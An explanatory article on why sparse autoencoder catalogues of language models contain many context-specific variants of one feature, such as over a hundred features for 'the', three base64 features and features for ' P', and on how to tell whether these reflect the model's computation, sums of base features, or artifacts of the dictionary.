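# Many features for one concept: context-specific variants in sparse autoencoder catalogues of language models

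## What a feature catalogue contains, and three explanations of repeated features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to express the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. These items are called features, and each tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or the word "the". Research groups have published catalogues of these features for many models, often on a website where anyone can look up which text activates a feature.

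People who browse such a catalogue soon find several features that seem to be about the same thing. In a dictionary for one small model, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found more than a hundred features for the word "the", each active in its own kind of text. Features that share a token or concept but are active in different contexts are context variants. Anyone who wants to monitor a concept inside a model, or switch it off, needs to know how many features it has. Understanding how the model works also requires knowing whether the model itself separates these cases or the SAE introduced the divisions.

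### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token. It has a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. In lecture slides, Pavlick (2024) describes each layer as making an intermediate update to the predicted next token and passing the result to the next layer through a running total, the residual stream. Finally, the model converts its last vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities.

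Layers also move information between tokens, which is the only way context can affect a token's vector. The vector at "the" in a physics article can therefore reflect the article as well as the word.

The numbers in an activation vector (the neurons) are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer model in which one of the 512 neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction (a particular combination of neurons). This is possible if only a few properties are present at a time. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

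### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the activation vector of one token. The encoder computes an activation for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

Here w_i is a vector of learned weights, b and c_i are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature with a result of zero is inactive on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

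x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each d_i is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one, and f_i(x) is the amount of it that goes into the sum. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over billions of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activation sizes multiplied by a constant λ that sets its weight relative to the error. Directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

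The width of a dictionary is the number of features in it. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features wide on the same 512-neuron layer. L0 is the number of features active on a token, and L1 is the sum of their activations. A token with activations of 3, 1 and 0.5 has an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 4.5. The early SAEs penalised L1 rather than L0 because L1 changes smoothly during training, whereas L0 is a count and changes in whole steps.

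Newer SAEs control L0 more directly. TopK SAEs keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU SAEs set every activation below a learned threshold to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models with a penalty on the squared gap between L0 and a target. The dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million features, and the targets range from 10 to 150 active features. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), for Alibaba's Qwen models, has dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features and keeps 50 or 100 features per token.

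The loss has no term for concepts, and the standard version has no term for what the model goes on to do with x. (McDougall and colleagues finetuned a few of their SAEs with an extra term for the model's predictions.) If an SAE puts "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics into separate entries, the training therefore shows only that this is a low-loss way to reconstruct vectors. Because training ignores a feature's effect on the output, Bricken and colleagues use that effect as a separate check on whether the feature matters to the model.

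### What a catalogue entry shows

Neuronpedia, an open-source site, is probably the largest public collection of these dictionaries. It has catalogues for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, among others, and a search over 50 million features and other vectors. According to its guide, *SAE Features*, a standard entry contains passages of text on which the feature was most active, a short automatic label (sometimes with a score), the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most, and a box for trying the feature on new text. Many entries also list the nearest features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.

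Neuronpedia's entry 16783, from a dictionary of about 262,000 features for layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, is labelled "positive evaluations of features and support", and the tokens it promotes include "documentation" and "support". Another Neuronpedia entry, labelled "documentation links and related topics", lowers the logit of "documentation" and raises those of "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation". A search for "documentation" might well return both entries, although they have opposite effects on that token's logit. The second feature is active on about six tokens in 100,000, and the site lists no known activating examples for it, so a reader can judge it only by its label and output tokens.

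Feature labels can be unreliable. *Qwen-Scope* describes the usual method, in which a stronger language model receives texts on which the feature is strongly active and writes a short description of what they share. One setting on Neuronpedia gives the labelling model 24 tokens of text around each of the strongest activations and the ten tokens the feature most promotes. One label there opens with the model's rough working, a list of tokens followed by a note to look for commonalities. A subtler problem for context variants is that a label based on a few top examples may name the word but miss the context, or name the context but miss the word. As a result, two variants can have the same label, and near-duplicates can be labelled differently.

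The examples also have gaps, because they come from a sample of text. *From Input to Output* (2026) scanned all 255,994 candidate tokens one at a time, and none of them activated a particular layer-18 feature. With the word "Despite" in front, 39 of the same tokens activated it.

### Features for tokens, for contexts and for both

A token feature is active on a given token wherever it occurs, for example on every "the". A context feature is active throughout a kind of text, such as a DNA sequence, whatever the current token. A token-in-context feature is active only on a given token in a given kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose or an opening angle bracket in HTML. Bricken and colleagues mention the idea of treating token-in-context features as one family with two coordinates, a token and a context. On that view, the catalogue is a table with a row for each token and a column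 for each context, and the variants of "the" make up one row.

Some cells in that table are unsurprising. "Die" is an article in German but a verb or the word for a gaming cube in English, and a model that confused these uses would predict badly. It is much harder to explain why "the" has separate features in physics and mathematics, since it has the same grammatical function in both.

### Local and compositional codes

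The terms for this come from an older debate about brains and neural networks. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) wrote that the simplest way to represent a set of things is to use one unit for each, which they called a local representation. Olah (2023), in an informal note also titled *Distributed Representations*, explains the alternatives with coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989.

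Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A local code has sixteen units, one for each pair, such as red circle or red square. A compositional code has eight units, four for colours and four for shapes, and represents a red circle by activating "red" and "circle" together. A dense code could number the sixteen objects in binary using only four units, but then no single unit would have a meaning of its own. Olah treats this dense code as a case of superposition, which he distinguishes from composition.

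The local code can do things that the compositional code cannot, even though it looks wasteful. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. In the compositional code, "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" together could equally mean a blue circle and a red square. The local code also gives later units more freedom. Olah's example is a unit that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. This is trivial with a local code, which has one unit per pair. It is impossible with a compositional code if the later unit adds up its weighted inputs and fires above a threshold. The sums black + circle and white + triangle would each have to exceed the threshold, while black + triangle and white + circle would each have to stay at or below it. But both pairs of sums contain the same four weights, so their totals would have to be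 equal, which contradicts these conditions.

If subjects take the place of colours and words take the place of shapes, a feature for "the" in physics text is an entry in a local code. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) gives two possible explanations. Either the model uses a compositional code and a quirk of dictionary learning produces local entries, or the model really does use a local code, at least in part, and the dictionary captures it correctly. Looking for a "physics" direction in the model does not decide between them because, as Olah points out, a simple classifier could detect "red" in the purely local code by adding up the red units, even though that code has no "red" feature.

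### Three explanations

There are three explanations to test: Bricken's two hypotheses, and the possibility that the variants reflect neither kind of division in the model.

The model may compute something different in each context. Bricken and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and their argument uses the same algebra as the black circles. In their one-layer model, the logits are roughly a sum of contributions from the active features. If "the" and physics were separate features, the model would boost words that follow "the" and words common in physics, and "electron" would get both boosts. But "the" would add exactly as much to "electron" in a physics paper as in a recipe. A feature for the combination of "the" and physics would allow what they call "sharper" predictions, which could benefit the model. The argument is somewhat weaker for deeper models, where later layers can combine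 two separate features before the output. On this explanation, there is an ideal list of the model's own features, many of them close together, and a narrow dictionary merges neighbours because it has too few entries to separate them.

The variants may instead be composites, which are sums of base features such as "the" and physics text. The model adds two directions, and the SAE gives the sum its own entry because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. Bricken and colleagues concede that their L1 penalty may push too far in this direction. A composite can also stop the base feature from firing in the contexts the composite covers, which is called feature absorption. Base features may thus be hard to find in a catalogue even when the model uses them, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the broader concern that some ways of combining features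 could systematically hide important ones.

Finally, the dictionary's width or training may create the divisions. Bricken and colleagues allow that some features may be continuous ranges with no single direction. If the model represents how technical a text is on a continuous scale, a finite dictionary can only cover that range in pieces, and the number of pieces depends on how many entries are available. Chance also affects the divisions, because training starts from random weights and may settle on any of several equally good ways to divide the same activity.

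| Evidence | Separate computations | Sums of base features | Products of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | Each variant has a part that no sum of base directions supplies | Each variant lies close to a weighted sum, such as "the" plus physics | Variants divide one region, with no clear property of the text at the borders |
| Wider dictionaries | Splitting stops once every case in the model has an entry | New combinations keep appearing, common ones first | Splitting continues for as long as width grows |
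| Another random seed | The same variants return | Common combinations return, rare ones come and go | The borders move |
| Downstream effects | Base features cannot reproduce a variant's effect | Base features in the right amounts can | Neighbouring variants are nearly interchangeable |

All three explanations predict that variants of "the" will have similar directions, so high cosine similarity alone can't show which explanation is right. A better test compares four features. If variants are sums, the step from "the in mathematics" to "the in physics" should roughly match the step from "a in mathematics" to "a in physics", because both steps replace mathematics with physics.

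Feature splitting, in which several more specific features replace one feature as dictionaries widen, is just as ambiguous while it is under way. Rare cases contribute little to the reconstruction error, so they will tend to get entries late whether they are separate computations or combinations. The two possibilities differ only in where the splitting ends, and a dictionary may never be wide enough to reach that point.

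Retraining an SAE with a different random seed changes its starting weights but keeps the model, the text and the pressure towards sparsity the same. A variant that disappears after retraining was probably an accident of training, but one that reappears may still be a composite, because the same pressure can produce the same composite twice. McDougall and colleagues released versions of some of their SAEs trained with extra seeds, so other researchers can make this comparison.

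Downstream effects come closest to distinguishing a variant that the model really computes from a sum of base features. The more useful test replaces the variant with the base features and checks whether any predictions fail to recover. Deleting "the in physics" and finding that physics nouns become less likely shows little, because deleting a plain sum of "the" and physics would have the same effect.

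The three explanations can apply to different features in the same catalogue. "Die" in German could be a separate computation, while "the in physics" is a sum and two neighbouring features for legal prose are artifacts of the dictionary's width. More than one explanation can also apply to a single feature. Most of its direction might be "the" plus physics, with a small remainder that the model uses to sharpen its prediction. Whether that remainder gets its own entry could still depend on how many entries the SAE has.

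## More than a hundred features for the word "the"

Bricken and colleagues found the "the" features in a very small language model, which they describe as in some sense the simplest one they profoundly don't understand. It has one attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by one layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection that includes a lot of scientific writing.

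Runs A/0 to A/5 of the team's dictionaries for those neurons use the same sparsity penalty but increase in width. A/0 has 512 features, A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384 and A/5 has 131,072. A feature's name combines its run and number, so A/0/341 is feature 341 in run A/0.

In A/4, one of the wider runs, with at least 22,000 features, more than a hundred features respond mainly, though not always exclusively, to "the". The team saw the same pattern for "a", "of" and full stops, and had not expected any of it. The number is less surprising as a share of the dictionary, since a hundred features are under 1% of A/4 and "the" is about one word in twenty in English prose. An SAE reduces its average error most by improving on common cases, so training favours assigning features to "the" whatever the model does internally.

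### How the mathematical "the" divides

The narrowest run has three features for different kinds of technical text. One of them, A/0/341, is active on "the" in mathematical prose. The dictionary with 16,384 features contains much more specific versions of these features.

| Width | Feature | Text | Nouns it promotes after "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | A/0/341 | Mathematical prose in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
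| 16,384 | A/2/15021 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | A/2/4878 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | A/2/2609 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The nouns in the first row could appear in almost any mathematical text, but few people outside physics write "the Lagrangian". The wider runs also separate "the" from "a", which tends to come before slightly different noun phrases.

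A/0/341 fires on "the" and, less strongly, on words like "this" and "special", which can also come before a noun. Bricken and colleagues therefore suggest that such features can also be read as actions. On this reading, A/0/341 makes a mathematical noun phrase more likely, which is most often useful after "the". The hundred features would then be predictions about what follows "the" rather than meanings of the word. That makes their number easier to accept, because "the" does the same grammatical job in topology and machine learning but is followed by different nouns.

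The action reading could also explain why variants have similar directions. In the team's example, features for full stops in different contexts would all predict a space and a capital letter, and features with similar effects on the output will tend to need similar patterns of neurons. The same should hold for variants of "the", since they all promote nouns.

Even A/0, which has only as many features as the layer has neurons, contains a token-in-context feature, A/0/341. Having too many spare entries probably doesn't explain this feature. The sparsity penalty could still have produced it, since A/0 has the same penalty as the wider runs.

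To trace features from one width to the next, the team compared when they fire, using a measure called masked cosine similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity works badly here because a broad feature is active on many tokens that a narrow one ignores. Suppose a broad feature fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow feature fires with strength 1 on four of those tokens and nowhere else. The cosine similarity of their activations is

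4 / (√100 × √4) = 0.2

which looks like a weak relationship, even though the narrow feature falls entirely inside the broad one. The masked version computes the similarity twice, once on only the tokens where the broad feature fires and once on only the tokens where the narrow one does, and keeps the larger result. On the narrow feature's four tokens the two agree exactly, so the result is 1. Bricken and colleagues drew a link wherever the value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the diagram small enough to read.

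Features both split and merge from one width to the next, so these links don't form the tree that simple subdivision would produce, with one broader parent for every narrow feature. This is partly because the measure is high whenever a narrow feature's tokens fall inside a broad feature's tokens, and the same tokens can fall inside two broad features. For example, "the" in a paper on gravitation could belong both to a feature for "the" in technical prose and to a feature for physics text.

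A table of words and contexts would have this structure, whether its cells were separate computations or sums. But a dictionary that merely drew the boundaries between features differently at each width would also produce features with two parents, wherever a new feature covered parts of two old ones. The shape of the graph therefore doesn't favour any of the three explanations.

### What a separate feature could add to a prediction

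If the model uses a compositional code and the SAE merges "the" and physics into composite features, a better training method should be able to recover the separate features from the same model. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* warns that some ways of combining features might also create several "echo" vectors for one concept, which could have different effects on the output.

Bricken and colleagues nonetheless expect the model to use a local code to some extent, for the sake of sharper predictions. Some invented numbers help to see how strong this argument is. Take the logit of "Lagrangian" under a compositional code:

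logit = base + T (if the current token is "the") + P (if the text is physics)

Let T be 2.3 and P be 6.9. When the model turns logits into probabilities, adding an amount x to a logit multiplies the word's odds by eˣ, measured against a word whose logit stays the same. "The" on its own therefore multiplies the odds of "Lagrangian" by about 10, and physics on its own by about 1,000. Together they add 9.2 to the logit, which multiplies the odds by 10,000:

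| Current token | In a recipe | In a physics paper |
|---|---|---|
| Some other word | × 1 | × 1,000 |
| "the" | × 10 | × 10,000 |

The additive code already makes a fairly sharp prediction, because it favors words that suit both the grammar and the subject. "Oven" gets a boost from "the" but none from physics. "Oscillates" gets a boost from physics, but "the" counts against it because a verb rarely follows an article. "Lagrangian" gets a boost from both and ends up far ahead of the other two.

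What it can't do is give a bonus for the combination alone. Suppose that in real physics papers the odds of "Lagrangian" after "the" are 100,000 times the baseline, which requires a logit increase of 11.5 rather than 9.2. The model could raise T by the missing 2.3, but "Lagrangian" would then be ten times too likely after "the" in recipes. Raising P by 2.3 would make it ten times too likely after every other word in physics papers. Only a third term, active when both conditions hold, can correct one cell of the table without disturbing the others. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is

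11.5 − 2.3 − 6.9 + 0 = 2.3

A feature for "the" in physics can supply it.

Some such interactions seem likely, though whether language contains many of them is an empirical question. In everyday prose "energy" often has no article, as in "save energy", but physicists regularly write "the energy of the system". "The" should therefore raise the odds of "energy" more in physics than elsewhere, so no single value of T fits both. For a word like "Lagrangian", which takes an article in much the same way everywhere, the interaction may be close to zero.

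The design of the one-layer model also supports the argument. Apart from a rescaling step, each logit in that model is the sum of contributions from the current token directly, from attention and from the neurons. The direct contribution can raise the logits of nouns after every "the", and attention can raise those of words that suit the earlier text. Neurons that only repeated these two contributions would add little. Bricken and colleagues note that neurons are well placed to detect combinations of several tokens, so it would make sense for training to use them for the cases that a sum handles badly. Many later catalogues instead describe the residual stream, where these contributions are mixed, so a plain sum of a "the" feature and a physics feature is easier to imagine there.

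The lists of promoted nouns are not evidence for sharper predictions. A feature with an interaction would promote "the gauge" and "the spacetime", but so would a plain sum of two base features, since the sum also favours nouns from physics. Logit effects in this model follow almost linearly from a feature's direction, so if the direction is a sum of two base directions, its logit effects are approximately the sum of theirs. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to replace the variant with those base features and check whether any predictions get worse.

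### The same features in a second model

To test whether the features were accidents of one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second model, B, with the same design and text but different random starting weights. They trained a matching dictionary, B/1, on its activations. For each feature in A/1, they found the B/1 feature whose activations rose and fell most closely with its own over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation between these best matches was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same comparison between the two models' neurons gave 0.46, but each neuron had only 512 possible matches, while each feature had about 4,000.

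Features that fire together across the two models also seem to predict the same tokens, but this is hard to see from their raw logit effects. In the most extreme case, both features fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the whole vocabulary are negatively correlated. Both strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and their effects differ only on tokens that had almost no chance of appearing. The team therefore multiplied each activation by the feature's logit effect on the token that actually followed. Pairs that were similar on this measure mostly had similar activations too.

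This makes it unlikely that a typical A/1 feature is an accident. It is much weaker evidence on whether a variant of "the" is a separate computation or a sum, because the two models were trained on the same text. Physics nouns follow "the" in physics papers for both models, and both dictionaries had the same penalty, so the same composites could form twice. Bricken and colleagues similarly concede that reproducible features might still come from dictionary learning itself, if it produces them consistently. The comparison also used dictionaries of 4,096 features, while the hundred variants come from the much wider A/4, where many features are rarer and may be less stable.

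Another experiment partly addresses the problem of shared data. The team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in model A, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and the full stop. The rest fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the team could not interpret them sensibly. An SAE can thus find token features in a network that has learned nothing, presumably because the token is in the input. A feature for "the" in topology apparently requires a trained model, but that model could still represent the word and the topic separately.

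Results from the shuffled model also exposed a weakness in automatic labels. The team had Claude, a language model, describe each feature and then use the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score on this test than the trained model's. When a feature fires on every instance of one token, a description naming that token makes its activations easy to predict, and a high score doesn't show whether the network does anything useful with the feature.

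### Near-identical labels in GPT-2 small

Features for "the" also appear in deeper models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported one that is active only on "the", and another that fires only on apostrophes but misses some of them. The catalogues for GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model OpenAI released in 2019, contain many more features for "the".

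In one catalogue of 24,576 features for layer 8, at least four features have almost the same label on Neuronpedia. Two are labelled "instances of the word 'the'", a third label differs only by a full stop, and the fourth has "frequent occurrences" instead of "instances". A Neuronpedia user gave one of the four an additional, more informative label, "The word 'the' in the context of time". Seven of the ten words that this feature promotes most relate to time, including "millennium", "morning" and "semester". The other three are "fray", "journey" and "ordeal".

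Four more entries, from several GPT-2 small catalogues, show how much the labels can leave out:

| Entry | Layer and width | Automatic label | Among the words it promotes most | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia 46183 | 8; 49,152 | instances of the word "the" in various contexts | end, expiration, onset, arrival | 0.056% of tokens |
| Neuronpedia 23253 | 8; 24,576 | references to the concept of "the" or related terms in various contexts | exact, extent, specifics, whereabouts | 0.231% |
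| Neuronpedia 6894 | 8; 32,768 | the definite article "the" in various contexts | avenues, factors, claimants, pillars | 0.186% |
| Neuronpedia 8896 | 4; 24,576 | occurrences of the word "the" | outset, standpoint, confines, depths | 0.198% |

The last column shows that the features whose labels mention "various contexts" are not general features for "the", despite that wording. The word makes up roughly 4% of the tokens in English web text, so even if these features fired on nothing else, each would cover only about 1% to 6% of its occurrences. They must be selecting particular instances, but the labels don't specify which ones.

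The promoted words suggest that these variants may differ in the phrase before "the" rather than in a subject such as physics. "Outset", "standpoint", "confines" and "depths" all go naturally after "from the". Plural nouns such as "factors" and "pillars" often follow "one of the", and "whereabouts" and "specifics" are things that people know or reveal. A labelling model that searched unrelated news articles for a shared topic would find none, and could easily label the contexts "various". Anyone can check this guess by typing "from the" and "to the" into the entry's test box. The word lists are only a rough guide, because the site derives them from the feature's direction and leaves out the effect of later layers.

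Labels are also a poor guide to whether two features are related. Entries 46183 and 23253 come from a series of dictionaries of different widths that Bloom published for the same layer in *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small*. Despite their similar labels, it is doubtful that the feature from the wider dictionary is a fragment of the other, because their lists of ten promoted words share only "slightest". Settling the question would require comparing their activations on the same text, for example with masked cosine similarity.

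Two other features have exactly the same label as 46183. One promotes "hope" and "Alps" and comes from a dictionary made by a related method, and the other is for the output of an attention layer. One feature can also have different labels. An older labelling model described entry 8896 as marking "the" in "specific contexts", and a newer one dropped the qualification.

This makes searching labels an unreliable way to count variants. The search would miss any feature whose label names the context but not the word, and it would not show whether the features it found fire on the same instances of "the".

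Bricken and colleagues used a labelling procedure that guards against part of the problem. They showed Claude texts on which a feature was active, along with ten examples of the feature's top tokens in other contexts. For the machine learning "the", these would be ordinary uses of "the" on which the feature might well be inactive. The test of the label included twenty more such examples. The label "the" alone would predict activity on all of them and score badly.

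### Counts in later catalogues

No one seems to have published a count of "the" variants for Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope like the one for A/4. Such a count is possible, since *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models and Neuronpedia now also hosts dictionaries for Gemma 4 and Olmo 3. But a raw count would be hard to compare with the 2023 figure. A/4 has more than 40 times as many features as its layer has neurons, whereas most Qwen-Scope dictionaries are 16 times as wide as the activation vectors they reconstruct. Fewer "the" features in Qwen-Scope might only mean that the dictionary had less room for them.

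*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest as candidates for representing reasoning, in models that include Gemma 3. For between 30% and 78% of these features, depending on the model, layer and text, just 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the feature's total activation. Features tied to a few words are evidently still common, even among candidates for something as abstract as reasoning, but these figures don't measure how many features share a word.

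*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) grouped the single-token features in layer 0 of GPT-2 small by token frequency. The thousand or so most common tokens accounted for 5.7% of these features, and the next 9,000 for 66.5%, or about 7.4% per thousand tokens. Very common words therefore had, if anything, slightly fewer features each. The paper's explanation is that the model relies on contextual or compositional features for function words. The result is also to be expected so early in the network, where a token's vector contains little information about its context. A similar breakdown for layer 8 would be a better test of whether "the" is unusual.

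The nearest thing to a general figure is much lower than a hundred. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the features behind a chatbot's persona, cites averages of about 1.5 to 3 features per concept from Gemma Scope and from SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. These averages come from k-sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from one feature, then from two or more, and measures how much each extra feature helps. This method easily detects a split between two features that each cover half the cases, but it could show "the" as barely split even if the word had a hundred variants that each covered 1% of its occurrences. Adding one more of those variants to the classifier would hardly improve it.

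## Three features for base64 text, and many for the letter P

Base64 text follows strict rules, so it shows one feature dividing into several more clearly than "the" does, where the exact boundary between physics and mathematics uses is hard to draw. Base64 encodes binary data, such as an image file, using only letters, digits and two symbols. It splits every 24 bits into four groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 characters. The results look like random strings ("Bq89mp") and appear in email attachments, web pages and source code.

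### From one feature to three

In the 512-feature dictionary A/0, Bricken and colleagues found a single base64 feature, A/0/45, which seems to be active on every token in base64 strings. It promotes short fragments that could plausibly come next, such as "Qg" and "zA". The 4,096-feature dictionary A/1 has three features that together cover about the same tokens, and the even larger A/2 has many more.

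| Width | Feature | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | A/0/45 | All base64 tokens | Base64 fragments |
| 4,096 | A/1/2357 | Mostly letters | Base64 fragments |
| 4,096 | A/1/2364 | Mostly single digits | Base64 fragments, but digits much less |
| 4,096 | A/1/1544 | Strings that encode ordinary text | Base64 fragments |

The letter feature, A/1/2357, is probably not an artifact of one training run, because the team's second model has a feature whose activations correlate with it at 0.85. The closest neuron in the first model correlates with it at only 0.18, and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

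A/1/2357 tends to be inactive on single digits, though, so it has gaps as a base64 detector that A/0/45 did not have. Arabic script is similarly split between features in A/1. In a set of random examples, the main Arabic feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

### What a lone digit reveals

Because of how the tokenizer builds its vocabulary, a digit in a random string helps predict the next token, even though it should not help predict the next character. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding. The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. For example, merging "th" and "e" creates the token "the".

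Pairs of digits are common too, so "89" becomes a token. From then on the tokenizer cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", and it never produces "8" and "9" as separate neighbours. A model that receives the token "8" by itself can therefore rule out "9" as the next token, along with every other single digit. (A run of three digits is a partial exception, since the tokenizer may cut "789" into "7" and "89".)

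This information slightly improves the model's predictions. Digits are 10 of the 64 characters, so a model that ignored the token boundary would give about 16% of its probability to continuations that start with a digit. Moving all of that probability to the other continuations would make each of them 64/54, or about 1.19, times as likely. This would reduce the loss by roughly a quarter of a bit at every lone digit.

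The features' effects on the output fit this explanation. Joshua Batson (posting as thebasepoint, 2023), one of the paper's authors, reported that the letter and digit features have highly correlated logit weights, with ten exceptions. These are presumably the ten single digits, which the digit feature suppresses.

That match is better evidence than a neat description of when the features fire. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on models with random weights often get label scores similar to those for trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports comparable scores even when parts of the SAE itself are frozen at random values. But the ten low logits can't come from the SAE's training, which ignores effects on the output, so the model must have learned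 that pattern.

Other experiments confirm that language models learn such patterns. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, give the example of a language with two letters, A and B, and a vocabulary of "A", "B" and "AA". In the raw text, an A can follow another A. But another A never follows the token "A", because the tokenizer would have merged the two into "AA". They also trained a transformer on tokenized text from a somewhat more complicated random process, and it learned the same kind of bias.

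The effect can be large in models people use. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model the text "natural language processin". The model assigned the missing "g" a probability of 0.002, because its tokenizer always writes "processing" as one token. Across prompts in Chinese, German and code that stopped partway through a token, models gave the correct continuation about a thousandth of its usual probability, and larger models did no better.

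The digit feature tracks a real difference in what comes next, but its effect could still be the sum of two more general components. The tokenizer joins digits in dates and prices just as it does in base64, so a lone digit rules out another single digit in every kind of text. One component could promote base64 fragments wherever the text is base64, and a second could make the ten digits less likely after any lone digit. Their sum would produce the predictions of A/1/2364. In the terms of the "Lagrangian" example, the interaction may be close to zero, in which case the model could make these predictions without a special unit for digits in base64.

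Hexadecimal strings, which use the digits and the letters A to F and have their own feature in A/1, would be a good test of whether the digit feature is a sum. If it is, the change in neuron activity between letters and lone digits should be about the same in hexadecimal as in base64.

Another test would use a different tokenizer. Google's Gemma models give every digit its own token, so a single-digit token gives no evidence about whether another digit follows. Neuronpedia has a feature labelled "base64 encoding" in a 16,000-feature dictionary for layer 24 of Gemma 3 12B, although a second label describes it more broadly as firing on identifiers that mix letters and digits. If wider Gemma dictionaries also divide base64 into letters and digits, the two features should have similar weights for the digits. A digit feature that suppressed digits would count against the tokenizer explanation.

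### Strings that encode text

The third feature, A/1/1544, seemed at first to fire on some base64 strings and not others for no obvious reason. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", the base64 encoding of six spaces. Computers store a space as the eight bits 00100000. Three spaces in a row, split into groups of six bits, give 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g.

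Long runs of spaces are typical of indented computer code, so Brian Chen, another author, ran the feature's examples through a base64 decoder. According to thebasepoint, every one decoded to readable text, usually code. None of the top examples for the letter and digit features did.

Base64 is decoded in groups of four characters, and an excerpt may start in the middle of a group, so the team chose whichever stretch of each example gave the most printable characters. Short matches could be luck, since 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable and a random group of four characters therefore decodes to three printable ones about 5% of the time. For twelve random characters, the chance of an entirely printable result is only about 1 in 7,500, and even with the best of four starting points it is below 1 in 1,500. With the other two features as a comparison, luck is unlikely to explain the pattern.

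The distinction should also help with prediction. In ASCII, the standard code for English text, every byte begins with a zero bit, so the first character in each group of four base64 characters can only be a capital letter or one of a to f. This halves the options and excludes digits. Encoded English and source code also repeat themselves, which image data mostly does not. The model could benefit from this without decoding anything, by recognising common fragments such as "ICAg". "Encodes text" would then be a human summary of what those fragments have in common.

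Only base64 strings can encode text in base64, so this variant, unlike "the" in physics, doesn't combine two properties that also occur separately. The model might still represent such strings with a general base64 direction plus a smaller addition, and the dictionary may partly work this way too. thebasepoint describes the letter feature as active on all base64 strings except single digits. It would then fire alongside A/1/1544 on encoded text, although its top examples suggest that it fires less strongly there.

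The three features have similar directions, as expected, since they promote nearly the same tokens. Their encoder weights, which determine when each feature fires, differ more in direction. Bricken and colleagues interpret this as a way to stop similar features from responding to each other's inputs. But these weights are part of the SAE, so they show how the SAE distinguishes the three cases and don't establish whether the model has three units.

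### The letter P at the start of words

Several features seemed to cover the single context of base64 text. Other features in the narrow dictionaries puzzled the team because they seemed too simple. Many of them fire strongly on one token, apparently wherever it occurs. One fires on " P" (a space and a capital P), which the tokenizer uses to begin words that it has to split, such as " P" + "attern".

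Such a feature looks like a waste of neurons. The current token's direct contribution to the logits, which comes from a vector called its embedding, already amounts to a table of which tokens tend to follow which, known as bigram statistics. If the neurons added the same vector v after every " P", the model could get the same logits by adding v to the embedding of " P" and leaving the neurons out of it. (The swap would not be entirely free, because attention and the neurons also read the embedding.)

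Bricken and colleagues concluded that the model has many features for " P" in different contexts, which a narrow dictionary can't tell apart. Their wider dictionaries do contain a variety of " P" features that fire in different contexts and promote different continuations. But the team found these by looking through the features rather than by using the similarity measure that linked the mathematical features, so it is unclear how much of the narrow feature's activity they account for.

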